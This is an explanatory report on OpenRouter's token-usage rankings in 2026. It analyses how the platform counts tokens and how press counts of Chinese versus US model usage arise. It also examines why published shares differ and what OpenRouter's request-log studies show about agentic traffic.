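# Chinese AI models at the top of OpenRouter's token usage rankings

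## What OpenRouter is and how its ranking counts tokens

OpenRouter is a company that gives software developers a single connection to hundreds of AI models. It also publishes a ranking of those models by how much text each one processes, measured in tokens. In the week of 30 March to 5 April 2026, Chinese models held the top six places. A Chinese newspaper counted 12.96 trillion tokens for Chinese models that week and 3.03 trillion for US models. How well that lead reflects who uses which AI depends on what OpenRouter counts and whose traffic passes through it.

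### Tokens, prompts and caches

A language model processes text in tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. Developers also pay by the token. OpenRouter's ranking covers requests that arrive through its API, the interface that programs use to reach a model, while most people use AI in a chat window.

Prompt tokens are the input to a request: the question, standing instructions, files, the conversation so far, and anything else the program sends. Completion tokens are the output the model produces in reply. The two usually have different prices.

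Input costs much less when it repeats text the provider has just processed and cached, because the provider can reuse the intermediate results and skip most of the work. In OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), a study of the platform's traffic from December 2025 to November 2026, users paid nearly 8 times as much for the average uncached input token as for a cached one, and 28 times as much for the average output token.

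Caching matters because a model normally keeps no memory between requests, so software continuing a task has to send the earlier material again. An agent, a program that calls a model many times to finish one task, usually with tools, does this at every step. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code and calls the model ten times, and each call adds 1,000 tokens to the next prompt, 200 of them written by the model. The ten prompts grow from 10,000 tokens to 19,000 and total 145,000. With 2,000 tokens of output, the total is 147,000, for a job that contains about 19,000 tokens of distinct text. If every repeated token is cached, cached tokens make up 86% of the total but, at the average price ratios above, only about 38% of the bill.

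Those numbers are invented, and on the modest side. The average agentic request on OpenRouter in October 2026 carried 86,200 tokens.

### Developers and inference providers

The company that developed a model does not have to be the one that runs it. Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models private and decide who may run them, but customers can often still choose between hosts. For example, OpenRouter's home page lists three routes to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, through Google, Anthropic and Amazon.

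The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights, so any company with suitable computers can run the model and sell access. Companies that run models for paying customers are called inference providers, and several often compete to serve the same open-weight model at different prices and speeds.

OpenRouter lists each model under its developer and adds up its tokens across all providers. So a "Chinese model" in the ranking is one developed by an organisation in China, regardless of where it runs or who is paid to run it. If an American provider runs a DeepSeek model in an American data centre for an American customer, the tokens still count for DeepSeek.

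### The company

Developers buy credits from OpenRouter and can then send requests to any model in the same format. OpenRouter passes each request to an inference provider, which returns the answer and a token count, and OpenRouter deducts the cost from the developer's credits. It adds nothing to the providers' prices. Its income comes from a 5.5% fee on each purchase of credits, with a minimum of $0.80. When several providers offer a model, OpenRouter picks one. It used to send most of that traffic to the cheapest, but its routing system now weighs speed and reliability as well as price.

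Sacra's *OpenRouter*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, describes three kinds of customer: independent developers who want to try many models without opening many accounts, product teams that want a backup when one provider fails, and larger enterprises that want central billing and common rules for their staff. Orrick's *OpenRouter to be Acquired by Stripe to Help Businesses Optimize Token Routing* (2026), a law firm's notice, names NVIDIA, Zoom and Lovable among the customers. These customers all have a reason to want several models or several providers. A company that has settled on one developer's model can buy it directly and avoid OpenRouter's fee, so OpenRouter's customers are probably readier to switch than AI users in general.

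OpenRouter has grown so fast that any usage figure needs a date. The platform began in early 2023 and processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the week of 1 December 2025. When OpenRouter (2026) announced a $113 million funding round at the end of May, the weekly volume was 25 trillion. In the last full week of November it was 250 trillion, ten times the May figure. The April ranking therefore dates from when the platform was far smaller than it is today.

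In the year to November 2026, OpenRouter counted 3.13 quadrillion tokens in 209 billion requests, or about 15,000 tokens per request. The number of inference providers rose from 78 to 131 over that year. When OpenRouter (2026) announced its sale to Stripe, a payments company, in August, it said it had 90 employees and more than 10 million developers and companies as users. The price was over $7 billion, according to the headline of Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026). Stripe (2026) announced the completion of the purchase in November.

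### From a request to a place in the ranking

OpenRouter explains how it counts tokens on its public *LLM Rankings* page and in the documentation for the data feed behind it. Anyone may republish the figures with attribution, which helps explain why they appear so often in the press.

OpenRouter's ranking leaves out requests that a user or an app keeps private. The documentation lists the exclusions as private models, private endpoints and zero-data-retention traffic, which is sent on the condition that nobody stores the text. It doesn't say how much traffic is excluded, but the excluded traffic is probably not a random sample. Companies with confidential material have the most reason to ask for zero retention, and if they also prefer different models from everyone else, the ranking doesn't fully reflect that preference.

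For each remaining request, OpenRouter adds the prompt tokens and completion tokens together, weighting them equally. Its rules list no discount for cached tokens. If none applies, the agent in the example above adds 147,000 tokens to its model's total, and a page of text it sends ten times counts ten times.

OpenRouter then sums the requests by day, from midnight to midnight UTC (8 a.m. to 8 a.m. in Beijing). "This Week" on the page means the seven most recent complete days. A newspaper that wants figures for a Monday-to-Sunday week has to take them on the following Monday, as the Chinese business outlet Yicai did for the week that ended on 22 November.

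OpenRouter warns those who reuse its data that figures can also change after publication. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) puts the platform's total for the week to 22 November at 210 trillion tokens, up 8.2% on the week before. That implies about 194 trillion for the earlier week, but *State of AI 2026* gives 182 trillion. A revision may explain the difference, or the two totals may cover slightly different traffic. Either way, weekly totals are accurate only to within several percent.

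OpenRouter ranks each variant of a model separately. A free version has a different entry from the paid one, and a dated release has a different entry from its predecessor. This can change which model ranks first. In the ranking with data to 6 September 2026, Hy4 preview, from the Chinese company Tencent, led with 14.7 trillion tokens. Two releases of DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked fourth and fifth, with 12.4 trillion and 5.19 trillion. Combined, they would have ranked first with 17.6 trillion. Separate entries don't affect a country's total unless some variants rank too low to be included in the sum.

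The last rule, the cutoff on how many models are listed, matters most for comparing countries. The chart names the ten largest models and merges the rest into a single series, "Others". The data feed lists the fifty largest models each day, plus one row for the remainder. Press counts by country have used fewer models. Yicai Global added up nine in November, and Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), a mid-April analysis of the weekly data, also used the top nine.

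The Chinese share of tokens depends on whether it is measured against the top-ranked models or the whole platform. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨调用量整体大涨24%，神秘模型Ox Alpha空降榜首* (2026) found nine Chinese models among the top twenty in the week to 23 August. Together they processed 44.49 trillion tokens, which was 58.6% of the top twenty's total but 47.6% of the 93.4 trillion processed across the platform. The lower figure is a minimum for the Chinese share of the platform, since there are also Chinese models below the top twenty.

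### The same text, two token counts

The amount of text in a token can vary from one model to another, although all of this assumes that a token is a fixed unit. Before a model can process a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Developers build their own tokenizers, with different vocabularies.

The same text can add more tokens to one model's total than to another's if the models use different tokenizers. For example, a hypothetical tokenizer with both "unbelievable" and "results" in its vocabulary would count "unbelievable results" as two tokens. Another that has "results" but must build "unbelievable" from "un", "believ" and "able" would count four.

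Each row in the ranking shows the token count the provider reported, which OpenRouter does not convert to a common unit. OpenRouter cautions that a token in one row "is not directly comparable" to a token in another provider's row. It describes the "Others" row, which mixes many tokenizers, as only a rough magnitude.

Over long stretches of ordinary English, real tokenizers usually differ by much less than the factor of two in the example, though the gap can be wider in other languages. Even small differences can change the order of models with close totals. On 6 September, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was second with 12.9 trillion tokens, followed by two Chinese models with 12.4 trillion each. If OpenAI's tokenizer cut the same text into 5% more pieces than the other two, Luna would have processed slightly less text than either of them. Tokenizers alone are very unlikely to explain the April gap,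 which was more than four to one.

Models also differ in how much they write. A model that produces three pages of reasoning before answering a question gets a higher token count than one that answers it in a paragraph.

### What the ranking does not establish

OpenRouter says, under the heading "What these rankings do not establish", that its rankings measure adoption, not quality, so a high place is no evidence of accuracy or reasoning ability. The rankings cover traffic through OpenRouter, "not the whole market", and exclude use of a developer's own API. Token volume is not a count of requests, users or spending, and a higher total does not by itself mean that people prefer a model for a given task.

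The ranking excludes usage through developers' own APIs for both American and Chinese models, such as when a company buys Claude from Anthropic or DeepSeek's models from DeepSeek. OpenRouter's data cannot show which country's models have more uncounted usage.

Counting tokens gives agents more weight than counting requests would, because agents use more tokens per request. In November 2026, API keys that behaved like agents made 21% of the requests on OpenRouter and accounted for 79% of the tokens. The average agentic request counts as much in the ranking as about 25 requests from a key that behaves like a person typing. Requests are a better measure of how often developers use a model, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation counted them when it used OpenRouter's data to gauge how widely models had spread. Closed models account for nearly three quarters of spending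 on the platform, although open-weight models process most of the tokens.

Reports from China make these measures easy to confuse because their usual word for the weekly figure is 调用量, which English versions render as "call volume". A call is a request, but the figure is a number of tokens. The DoNews headline describes a "weekly token consumption" ranking in which "call volume" rose 24%, and the article uses both terms for the same quantity. Yicai Global likewise gives call volume in trillions of tokens. If the 12.96 trillion reported for one week of April were requests, it would be about 62 times the number that OpenRouter handled in the whole year to November.

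## The weekly ranking in April 2026 and the year around it

The April figures come from National Business Daily (每日经济新闻), a Chinese financial newspaper. Each Monday it separately totals the tokens of the Chinese and US models in OpenRouter's ranking for the previous week. On 6 April it reported in its headline that Chinese models had beaten US ones for the fifth week in a row. Global Times' *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026) carried the numbers in English on 7 April, followed by The Manila Times' *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026) on 8 April. Both articles attribute the top six places to OpenRouter, the totals to "media calculations" and the five-week run to National Business Daily.

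### Listed models and the rest

Two of the top six were versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus. The free version came first with 4.6 trillion tokens, and Qwen3.6 Plus Preview came third with 1.64 trillion. Alibaba had launched Qwen3.6 Plus on the Thursday of that week, and by Saturday it was processing more than 1.4 trillion tokens a day, a record for the platform.

The two English articles don't name the other four, which were probably the models that had led the week before. *China LLM usage tops US for fourth week* (Li, 2026) lists these as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro (3.96 trillion tokens), StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash (1.49 trillion), MiniMax M2.7 (1.29 trillion) and DeepSeek V3.2 (1.24 trillion). If so, their combined usage fell when Qwen arrived, from 7.98 trillion tokens to at most 6.72 trillion, which is all the April total leaves for them.

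National Business Daily counts only the models on OpenRouter's short list. *中国AI大模型调用量连续两周超越美国！神秘模型Hunter Alpha上榜*, by its reporter Song Xinyue (宋欣悦, 2026), gives the Chinese total for a week in March "among the listed models" (上榜的AI大模型中). Global Times left out the qualifier and wrote that Chinese models "accounted for 12.96 trillion tokens". Li's article puts all the Chinese models at 9.857 trillion tokens in the last full week of March and the six Chinese models in the top nine at 9.82 trillion, which shows how short the list was.

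OpenRouter's total for the April week was 27 trillion tokens. Subtracting 12.96 trillion and 3.03 trillion leaves 11 trillion, or 41%, that the newspaper assigned to neither country. Most of those tokens went to models used too little to make the list, which could be Chinese, American or from elsewhere.

### How large a listed total proves a lead

With so much usage unassigned, the listed total shows that Chinese models were ahead only if it is large enough. If the listed Chinese models processed C tokens out of a platform total of T, then all Chinese models together processed at least C, because there may be more of them below the list. All US models together processed at most the remaining T − C.

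A Chinese lead over the US is therefore certain only if the listed Chinese models account for more than half of the platform's total (C > T − C). This test does not use the US figure that newspapers print beside the Chinese one.

The April week does not meet it, at 48%. But US models could have been ahead only if they accounted for at least 9.93 trillion (90%) of the 11 trillion unassigned tokens, and more if any of the rest were Chinese. That is very unlikely, so the April count comes close to proving a Chinese lead, though it is a poor guide to the size of that lead.

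The earliest week in which Chinese models are known to have passed half of the tokens is 29 June to 5 July, when 宋 (2026), in *23.45万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续十周领跑，包揽榜单前六*, counted 23.45 trillion Chinese tokens out of 46.7 trillion (50.2%). By September their share was below half again. It was 49.3% in the week to 6 September (56.72 trillion of 115 trillion), according to 宋 (2026) in *中国AI大模型调用量连续十九周领跑*, and 48% a week later (61.2 trillion of 127 trillion), according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

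Chinese models' share of tokens was close to half in October. They had 86.74 trillion of 172 trillion tokens (50.4%) on 5-11 October, according to Chu (2026) in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. Two weeks later they had 93.54 trillion of 188 trillion (49.8%), based on figures in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Totals for the same week can differ by several percent between publications, so these figures don't establish whether Chinese models had a majority in either week.

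In November, by contrast, the listed Chinese models passed in every full week, including 16-22 November, when Yicai Global counted 111.16 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, or 53%.

### Fuller data for April

Counting by developer gives a better estimate for April than counting by model, because a developer's total includes its smaller models and so leaves fewer tokens unassigned. Codesota has developer totals for the last four weekly entries in its data, which end on 14 April. Chinese developers processed 39.9 trillion tokens, 52% of the total. The US developers in its table (Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) processed 28.0 trillion, or 37%.

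That leaves 11% unassigned, and Chinese developers would still be ahead even if all of it were American. This is good evidence that Chinese models led around the start of April, but their lead over the period was 1.4 to 1, compared with a headline ratio of more than 4 to 1 for the peak week.

Picking the peak week explains only part of the gap between the ratios. Codesota's four entries total about 76 trillion tokens, too few for four full weeks, so they probably cover 23 March to 12 April plus the first day or two of the next week. Over those three full weeks, the press counts total about 28.6 trillion Chinese tokens and 10.1 trillion US tokens. The short list therefore included roughly 70% of the Chinese tokens but only 36% of the American ones. American usage was spread over more models, many of them used too little to make the list.

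If the same proportions held in the week of 30 March to 5 April, Chinese models processed about 18 trillion tokens and American models about 8 trillion, or roughly two to one. Even this Chinese figure may be a little high, because the new Qwen model put an unusually large share of that week's Chinese traffic at the top of the list.

Data from June show the same bias. 宋 (2026), in *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑，美国份额一年内从72%跌至33%*, cites a report by the research firm Exponential View that found Google, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of OpenRouter's tokens fell from 72% in June 2025 to 33% in June 2026. A fall that large reflects a real change in what the platform's users choose. But the listed US models had only 9% of the tokens in the week of 22-28 June, so the list left out more than two thirds of those three companies' traffic. If their June share held that week, they processed about 15 trillion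 tokens, against at least 20 trillion for Chinese models. That would put the Chinese lead between 1.3 to 1 and 2 to 1, compared with 4.8 to 1 in the listed totals.

A longer list would also help, though it would not always be enough. DoNews's top-twenty count for August left out only 19% of tokens, but the Chinese models on it still accounted for less than half of the platform's total. OpenRouter's feed of the fifty largest models would leave out fewer tokens.

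### The weekly counts since November 2025

A year ago Chinese models barely appeared in the ranking. MiniMax M2 was the only one in the top nine in the week to 24 November 2025, according to Yicai Global. Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁) of Yicai reports that there were none in the week of 1 December, when xAI, Anthropic and Google held all nine places (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍*).

Chinese models first overtook US ones in the listed count in the week of 9-15 February, by 4.12 trillion tokens to 2.94 trillion, according to Deep News' *China's AI Token Usage Surpasses US for the First Time*. They widened the lead the following week and lost it the week after. On 2-8 March they overtook the US "again", according to a National Business Daily headline, with 4.19 trillion tokens. That was up 34.9%, which implies about 3.1 trillion the week before. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, announced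 the first overtaking on 28 February, near the end of the week in which Chinese models lost the lead.

The run that made news in April began on 2 March. Use of Chinese models grew quickly through the month, and Wallstreetcn's *For three consecutive weeks, the usage of domestic models* (2026) put it at 7.36 trillion tokens for 16-22 March. OpenRouter's total that week was 20.4 trillion, according to AI Large-Model Wave and Transformation Guide's *Chinese AI Models Overtake US in Call Volume for Three Weeks*, a post on a technology site.

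The Chinese total peaked with the April record, fell by more than half the next week and kept falling. In the week of 13-19 April, US models led by 4.908 trillion tokens to 4.441 trillion, Coinlive reported. Neither version of Qwen3.6 Plus was still in the top nine. The two versions had accounted for 6.24 trillion tokens at the peak, equivalent to most of the 8.5 trillion that the listed Chinese models lost in two weeks.

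The present run began on 27 April, counting back from 1-7 June, which is the sixth week in *中国AI大模型调用量连续六周超美国，全球前五中占四席* (宋, 2026). This implies that US models were ahead on 20-26 April. The run reached 30 weeks on 22 November and 31 on 29 November, so the listed Chinese models led in 39 of the 42 weeks from 9 February to 29 November.

The listed US total is much less steady than the Chinese one because it depends on two or three models staying on the list. In the week of 20-26 July only one stayed, and the US total fell 68% from the previous week. 东方财富网's *14.1倍领先！中国AI大模型周调用量领跑全球* (2026), a reprint of National Business Daily's count, describes Chinese models as "14.1 times ahead" in its headline.

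Two more counts complete the series. DoNews' *全球AI大模型周调用量榜单出炉，中国产品拿下前五中四席* covers 2-8 November, and EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026) covers the last full week of the month. Totals in the table are in trillions of tokens, and ≈ marks figures calculated backwards from the percentage change that a source reported for the following week.

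| Week | Listed Chinese models | Listed US models | Platform total | Chinese part of total | First place | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 24 Nov 2025 | One model | – | 7.18 | – | – | Yicai Global |
| 1-7 Dec 2025 | None | – | 6.18 | – | Grok 4.1 Fast | 刘 |
| 9-15 Feb 2026 | 4.12 | 2.94 | – | – | MiniMax M2.5 | Deep News |
| 16-22 Feb | 5.16 | 2.70 | – | – | MiniMax M2.5 | Deep News |
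| 9-15 Mar | 4.69 | 3.29 | ≈16.9 | 28% | MiniMax M2.5 | 宋 |
| 16-22 Mar | 7.36 | 2.95 | 20.4 | 36% | MiMo-V2-Pro | AI Large-Model Wave and Transformation Guide |
| 23-29 Mar | 9.86 | 3.01 | 22.7 | 43% | MiMo-V2-Pro | Li |
| 30 Mar-5 Apr | 12.96 | 3.03 | 27 | 48% | Qwen3.6 Plus (free) | Global Times |
| 6-12 Apr | ≈5.83 | ≈4.07 | – | – | – | Coinlive |
| 13-19 Apr | 4.44 | 4.91 | 20.6 | 22% | Not a Chinese model | Coinlive |
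| 1-7 Jun | 14.19 | 3.20 | 36.1 | 39% | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 宋 |
| 22-28 Jun | 20.39 | 4.25 | 46.7 | 44% | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 宋 |
| 29 Jun-5 Jul | 23.45 | 4.28 | 46.7 | 50.2% | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 宋 |
| 20-26 Jul | 33.0 | 2.34 | 58 | 57% | MiMo-V2.5 | 东方财富网 |
| 31 Aug-6 Sep | 56.72 | 16.54 | 115 | 49.3% | Hy4 preview | 宋 |
| 7-13 Sep | 61.2 | 21.8 | 127 | 48% | GPT-5.6 Luna | Yicai Global |
| 28 Sep-4 Oct | ≈57.5 | ≈16.2 | ≈166 | 35% | Unidentified | Chu |
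| 5-11 Oct | 86.74 | 18.97 | 172 | 50.4% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Chu |
| 19-25 Oct | 93.54 | 22.5 | 188 | 49.8% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | Yicai Global |
| 2-8 Nov | 116.18 | 13.98 | 210 | 55% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DoNews |
| 9-15 Nov | ≈119.1 | ≈14.8 | ≈194 | 61% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | Yicai Global |
| 16-22 Nov | 111.16 | 19.21 | 210 | 53% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | Yicai Global |
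| 23-29 Nov | 165.94 | 13.94 | 252 | 66% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | EconoTimes |

US models' token usage rose over the year, but their share fell. Between the April week and the last week of November, the listed US total grew 4.6 times and the listed Chinese total grew almost 13 times.

### Changes of leader

At least eleven models held first place between February and November. MiniMax M2.5 held it for five weeks from 9 February, MiMo-V2-Pro for two, and then the free Qwen3.6 Plus took over. Tencent's Hy3 preview reached the top in mid-May after its token usage tripled in a week. DeepSeek V4 Flash replaced it a week later and stayed for seven weeks.

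More companies shared the top places in the summer. In mid-July the top five models came from five different Chinese companies (Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai), according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 ranked first at the end of July. DeepSeek V4 Flash then returned to first place with more than 7 trillion tokens in a week, as LongPort's *Over 7 Trillion! DeepSeek V4 Flash Tops Global Weekly Usage* reported. Tencent released Hy4 preview on 28 August, and the model topped the ranking in its first full week.

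An American model led once in this period, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had 18.2 trillion tokens in the week of 7-13 September. It had 2.99 trillion in LongPort's August ranking. The listed Chinese models together still had nearly three times as many tokens as the listed US models in that September week.

Models further down the list change too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped off the list in late June after almost four months, and a month later the list had no Claude models for the first time in nearly a year. Anthropic was back by October, when Claude Opus 5.5's token usage doubled in a week and it ranked eighth. The investor Tunguz finds that the release of an open-weight model brings a burst of testing on OpenRouter, and that a cluster of releases leads to a lasting increase in total volume.

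A developer's position in the ranking can be more stable than that of any one of its models. 宋 (2026) calculated in *18.81万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续八周领跑* that DeepSeek's models together processed 8.65 trillion tokens in one week in mid-June, 18.5% of the platform's total. V4 Flash accounted for 4.94 trillion of those tokens. V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek released on 10 September, processed about a trillion tokens in its first 24 hours and was the top model the following week.

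Since 19 October DeepSeek has kept first place with a newer release, V4.1 Flash 1017. The model had 33.6 trillion tokens in its first week at the top and 100 trillion in the last full week of November. That was nearly 40% of all tokens on OpenRouter, and more than the other nine models in the top ten combined. The Chinese total now depends on one model even more than in April, when the free Qwen3.6 Plus supplied 35% of it. This time, though, the other listed Chinese models together had 66 trillion tokens, several times the US total.

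### Why published shares differ

Published figures for Chinese models' share of OpenRouter in February 2026 range from 6% to 86%, mostly because they are shares of different totals.

The highest figure, 85.7%, comes from Deep News and is four Chinese models' share of the tokens used by the top five models. Chinese models held four of the five places, so a high percentage was almost guaranteed.

Aigazine, a technology site, put the share at 61% and described it as the majority of all activity on OpenRouter, but this also looks like a share of the top models only. In the February counts, Chinese models had 58% of the listed models' tokens in one week and 66% in the next. In mid-March, the listed Chinese models had only 28% of the tokens on the whole platform.

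At the low end, Chu quotes the US broadcaster CNBC for a Chinese share of 6-13% of "uses" in February. If Chinese models' 4.12 trillion tokens in the week of 9-15 February were 13% of the total, OpenRouter would have processed about 32 trillion that week, a volume it didn't reach until the end of May. CNBC's figure must therefore refer to something else, such as a different period or measure of use.

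Similar shares of the whole platform can also cover different sets of models. Chu reports that the five leading models, all Chinese, received 47.9% of all tokens in the week of 5-11 October. The share in the nine-model count for the same week is 50.4%.

The length of the list affects the US total most. EconoTimes and Liu both counted 165.94 trillion Chinese tokens for 23-29 November, but EconoTimes counted 13.94 trillion for US models, while Liu, who used the top ten, counted 18.27 trillion. The difference of 4.33 trillion comes from a single US model in tenth place. Leaving it out raises the ratio of Chinese to US tokens from 9 to nearly 12, and turns a 5% weekly fall in US usage into a 27% fall.

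The model in tenth place was probably Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026), an article on the Chinese state portal China.org.cn, names it as the third US model on the previous week's list, alongside models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Working back from the weekly changes of the other US models leaves about 3.9 trillion tokens for Nemotron that week. If Nemotron was the model in tenth place, its usage grew by about a tenth, but the US total no longer included it.

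Sources differ even on OpenRouter's total weekly token usage. For the week of 9 November, the press reported 194 trillion tokens and OpenRouter's annual study reported 182 trillion. For the week of 1 December 2025, Liu gives 6.18 trillion and OpenRouter gives 5.4 trillion. For the last full week of November 2026, the reported figures are 252 trillion and 250 trillion.

The press total is higher in all three cases, by 7%, 14% and 1%. Ordinary revisions would probably go in both directions, so it seems more likely that the annual study leaves out some traffic that the public ranking includes. The published figures don't show which traffic. The difference could change the result of the half-of-total test in a close week, such as those of October, but not in the last week of November.

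### Stealth models

Developers sometimes test a model on OpenRouter under a made-up name without disclosing who built it. Such a stealth model can process trillions of tokens that nobody can reliably attribute to a country, at least until the developer identifies itself.

Hunter Alpha appeared on 11 March and ranked seventh that week, with 0.67 trillion tokens. National Business Daily called it a mystery model and evidently left it out of the Chinese total of 4.69 trillion. The three largest Chinese models made up 4.13 trillion of that total, and the remaining 0.56 trillion is less than Hunter Alpha's usage alone. A week later, Wallstreetcn combined the tokens of a Xiaomi test version, almost certainly Hunter Alpha, with those of the newly official MiMo-V2-Pro, and reported that Chinese models' usage had grown 56.9%. If Hunter Alpha's tokens are also added to the earlier week's total, the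 growth falls to 37%.

Owl Alpha had a larger effect. It ranked fourth in the week of 22-28 June, with an estimated 3.4 to 3.7 trillion tokens, based on the models just above and below it. On 30 June the Chinese delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0 and disclosed that Owl Alpha had been its test version. Adding Owl Alpha to the Chinese models, which the weekly count had not done, raises their share of the platform's total from 44% to 51% or 52%, so that week passes the half-of-total test.

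OpenRouter's removal of Owl Alpha on 1 July distorted the next count too. It freed a place on the list, and StepFun's Step 3.7 Flash entered at ninth with 1.55 trillion tokens, only 2% more than the week before. The newspaper reported that Chinese usage had grown by 3.06 trillion tokens, or 15%, but about half of that increase came from counting Step 3.7 Flash's tokens for the first time.

By late summer stealth models were reaching the top of the ranking. One called Ox Alpha was first in the week to 23 August, according to DoNews's headline. *Chinesische Modelle führen bei der weltweiten wöchentlichen KI-Nutzung* (2026), another China.org.cn article, reports that Space Bunny Alpha arrived on 23 September and was third by the end of that week. It had nearly 14 trillion tokens, compared with 14.2 trillion for all the listed US models together. Some independent testers suspected that MiniMax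 had built the model, but neither MiniMax nor OpenRouter had confirmed this when the article appeared.

The effect was probably largest the following week, 28 September to 4 October, though this is an inference. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had about 26 trillion tokens that week. Yicai Global counts DeepSeek's consecutive weeks at the top from 5 October, so V4.1 Flash was not first, and another model must have had more than 26 trillion. That model can't have been among the listed US models, which had about 16 trillion in total, or in the Chinese total, where only about 6 trillion remains after subtracting V4.1 Flash and the models from Z.ai, Xiaomi and Tencent.

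The simplest explanation is a stealth model that the newspaper assigned to neither country, and Space Bunny Alpha is the obvious candidate. This fits the following week's figures, when the unassigned part of the total shrank by about 26 trillion tokens, as it would if such a model had left the ranking or lost its users. If the model was Chinese, Chinese models accounted for about 50% of the platform's total for 28 September to 4 October, rather than the published 35%.

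## Request logs: who sends the tokens and for what work

The weekly ranking only totals tokens by model. OpenRouter's request logs contain more information about customers, and the company has published two studies of them. One covers the year to November 2025, when Chinese models were still a minor part of the traffic. The other covers the following year, when agents began sending most of the platform's tokens and Chinese models overtook American ones.

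### The 2025 study

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 100 trillion tokens. The five researchers worked at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They analysed metadata showing the time of each request, the model and provider, the numbers of prompt and completion tokens, and whether the model called a tool. They had no access to the text of any request.

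Metadata records how much text a model processed but not what the work was, so OpenRouter also sampled the prompts themselves. Its software sent up to the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25% of prompts, chosen at random, to a Google service that sorts text by topic. The researchers then grouped the topics into categories such as programming, roleplay and translation.

A 0.25% sample of billions of requests is large enough. The bigger problem is that it includes only customers who agreed to share data in return for a discount, so it probably leans towards people who care about price. The 1,000-character limit is also a problem for agents, whose prompts usually open with the same instructions at every step. The label may therefore describe the agent in general (e.g. as a coding assistant) rather than what it was doing at that step.

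Chinese open-weight models' share of weekly tokens rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some later weeks. Most of the growth came in the second half of 2025. Their share averaged 13% over the year, about the same as that of open-weight models from elsewhere (13.7%). Closed models from outside China averaged 70%.

The 13% is an average of weekly shares, and the later weeks were much busier. Models from the five Chinese developers in the study's table of open-weight models processed 23.3 trillion tokens, roughly 18% of the 127 trillion that OpenRouter handled in the year to November 2025. Chinese models therefore already had a sizeable share of the traffic when the weekly top nine included at most one of them.

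Roleplay, in which a model plays a character in a story or game, made up about 33% of the tokens on Chinese open-weight models. Programming and technology together made up the largest share, 39%, which the study calls a majority although it is less than half.

People used the two biggest Chinese developers' models for very different things. Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often accounted for more than two thirds of DeepSeek's tokens, while programming accounted for 40-60% of tokens on Alibaba's Qwen models. Programming and technology together accounted for more than 80% on Anthropic's Claude models. Across all models, programming grew from about 11% of tokens early in 2025 to more than half by November.

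### How OpenRouter identifies agents

The second study, *State of AI 2026*, covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens, 25 times the previous year's total. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter finds AI agents drive most token use on its platform* (2026) dates the study to 8 December and names Stripe, OpenRouter's new owner, as its publisher.

OpenRouter looked at API keys to separate agents from people. A key is a code that a program sends with each request to show which account to charge, and one customer can have several. A classifier scores each key from 0 to 1 using a weighted combination of seven signals. These include how often the key's requests call tools, how many tools they offer the model, how many turns they contain and how much time passes between them. OpenRouter calls a key agentic if it scores 0.5 or more, human if it scores below 0.25, and "mixed" if it scores in between.

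In October 2026 the two main groups looked like this:

| | Agentic keys | Human keys |
|---|---|---|
| Average turns per conversation | 112 | 6 |
| Requests that used a tool | 80% | 1% |
| Median time between requests | 8.5 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Average tokens per request | 86,200 | about 3,500 |

The first three rows are partly circular because the classifier uses turns, tools and timing to sort the keys. The labels also describe behaviour, not who is responsible for it. OpenRouter points out that a person may be closely supervising an agentic key. If a company runs both a chat window and a coding agent on one key, all of that key's tokens go under a single label.

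Still, the change over the year is too large for the choice of cut-offs to explain. Agentic keys sent 19% of tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. In the week of 23 November they sent 8.3 times as many tokens as human keys, so human keys sent near 10% of the total and mixed keys about 11%. Even if every mixed key belonged to a person typing, agents would have sent almost four times as many tokens as people.

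Human use of the platform grew, but agentic use grew much faster. Tokens from non-agentic keys increased about twelvefold, from roughly 4.4 trillion a week to 52 trillion, while agentic tokens increased nearly two hundredfold, from about 1 trillion to 197 trillion. These estimates apply the monthly shares to the weekly totals from the start and end of the year. The average agentic request also got longer, going from 11 times as many tokens as the average human request in December 2025 to 24 times as many by October 2026.

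### Why agents multiply tokens

The ten-call agent in the first section sent prompts totalling 145,000 tokens. If it made 100 calls instead, still starting from 10,000 tokens of context and adding 1,000 per turn, its last prompt would have 109,000 tokens. The prompts would average 59,500 tokens and total 5.95 million, which is 41 times as many tokens for ten times as many calls.

In general, if the starting context has C tokens and each turn adds g more, then n turns use

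nC + g × n(n − 1)/2

input tokens. The second part grows with the square of the number of turns, because the agent sends each new piece of text again on every later turn. In the example it accounts for 4.95 million of the 5.95 million tokens. The job contains only 109,000 tokens of distinct input, which the model processes about 55 times over on average.

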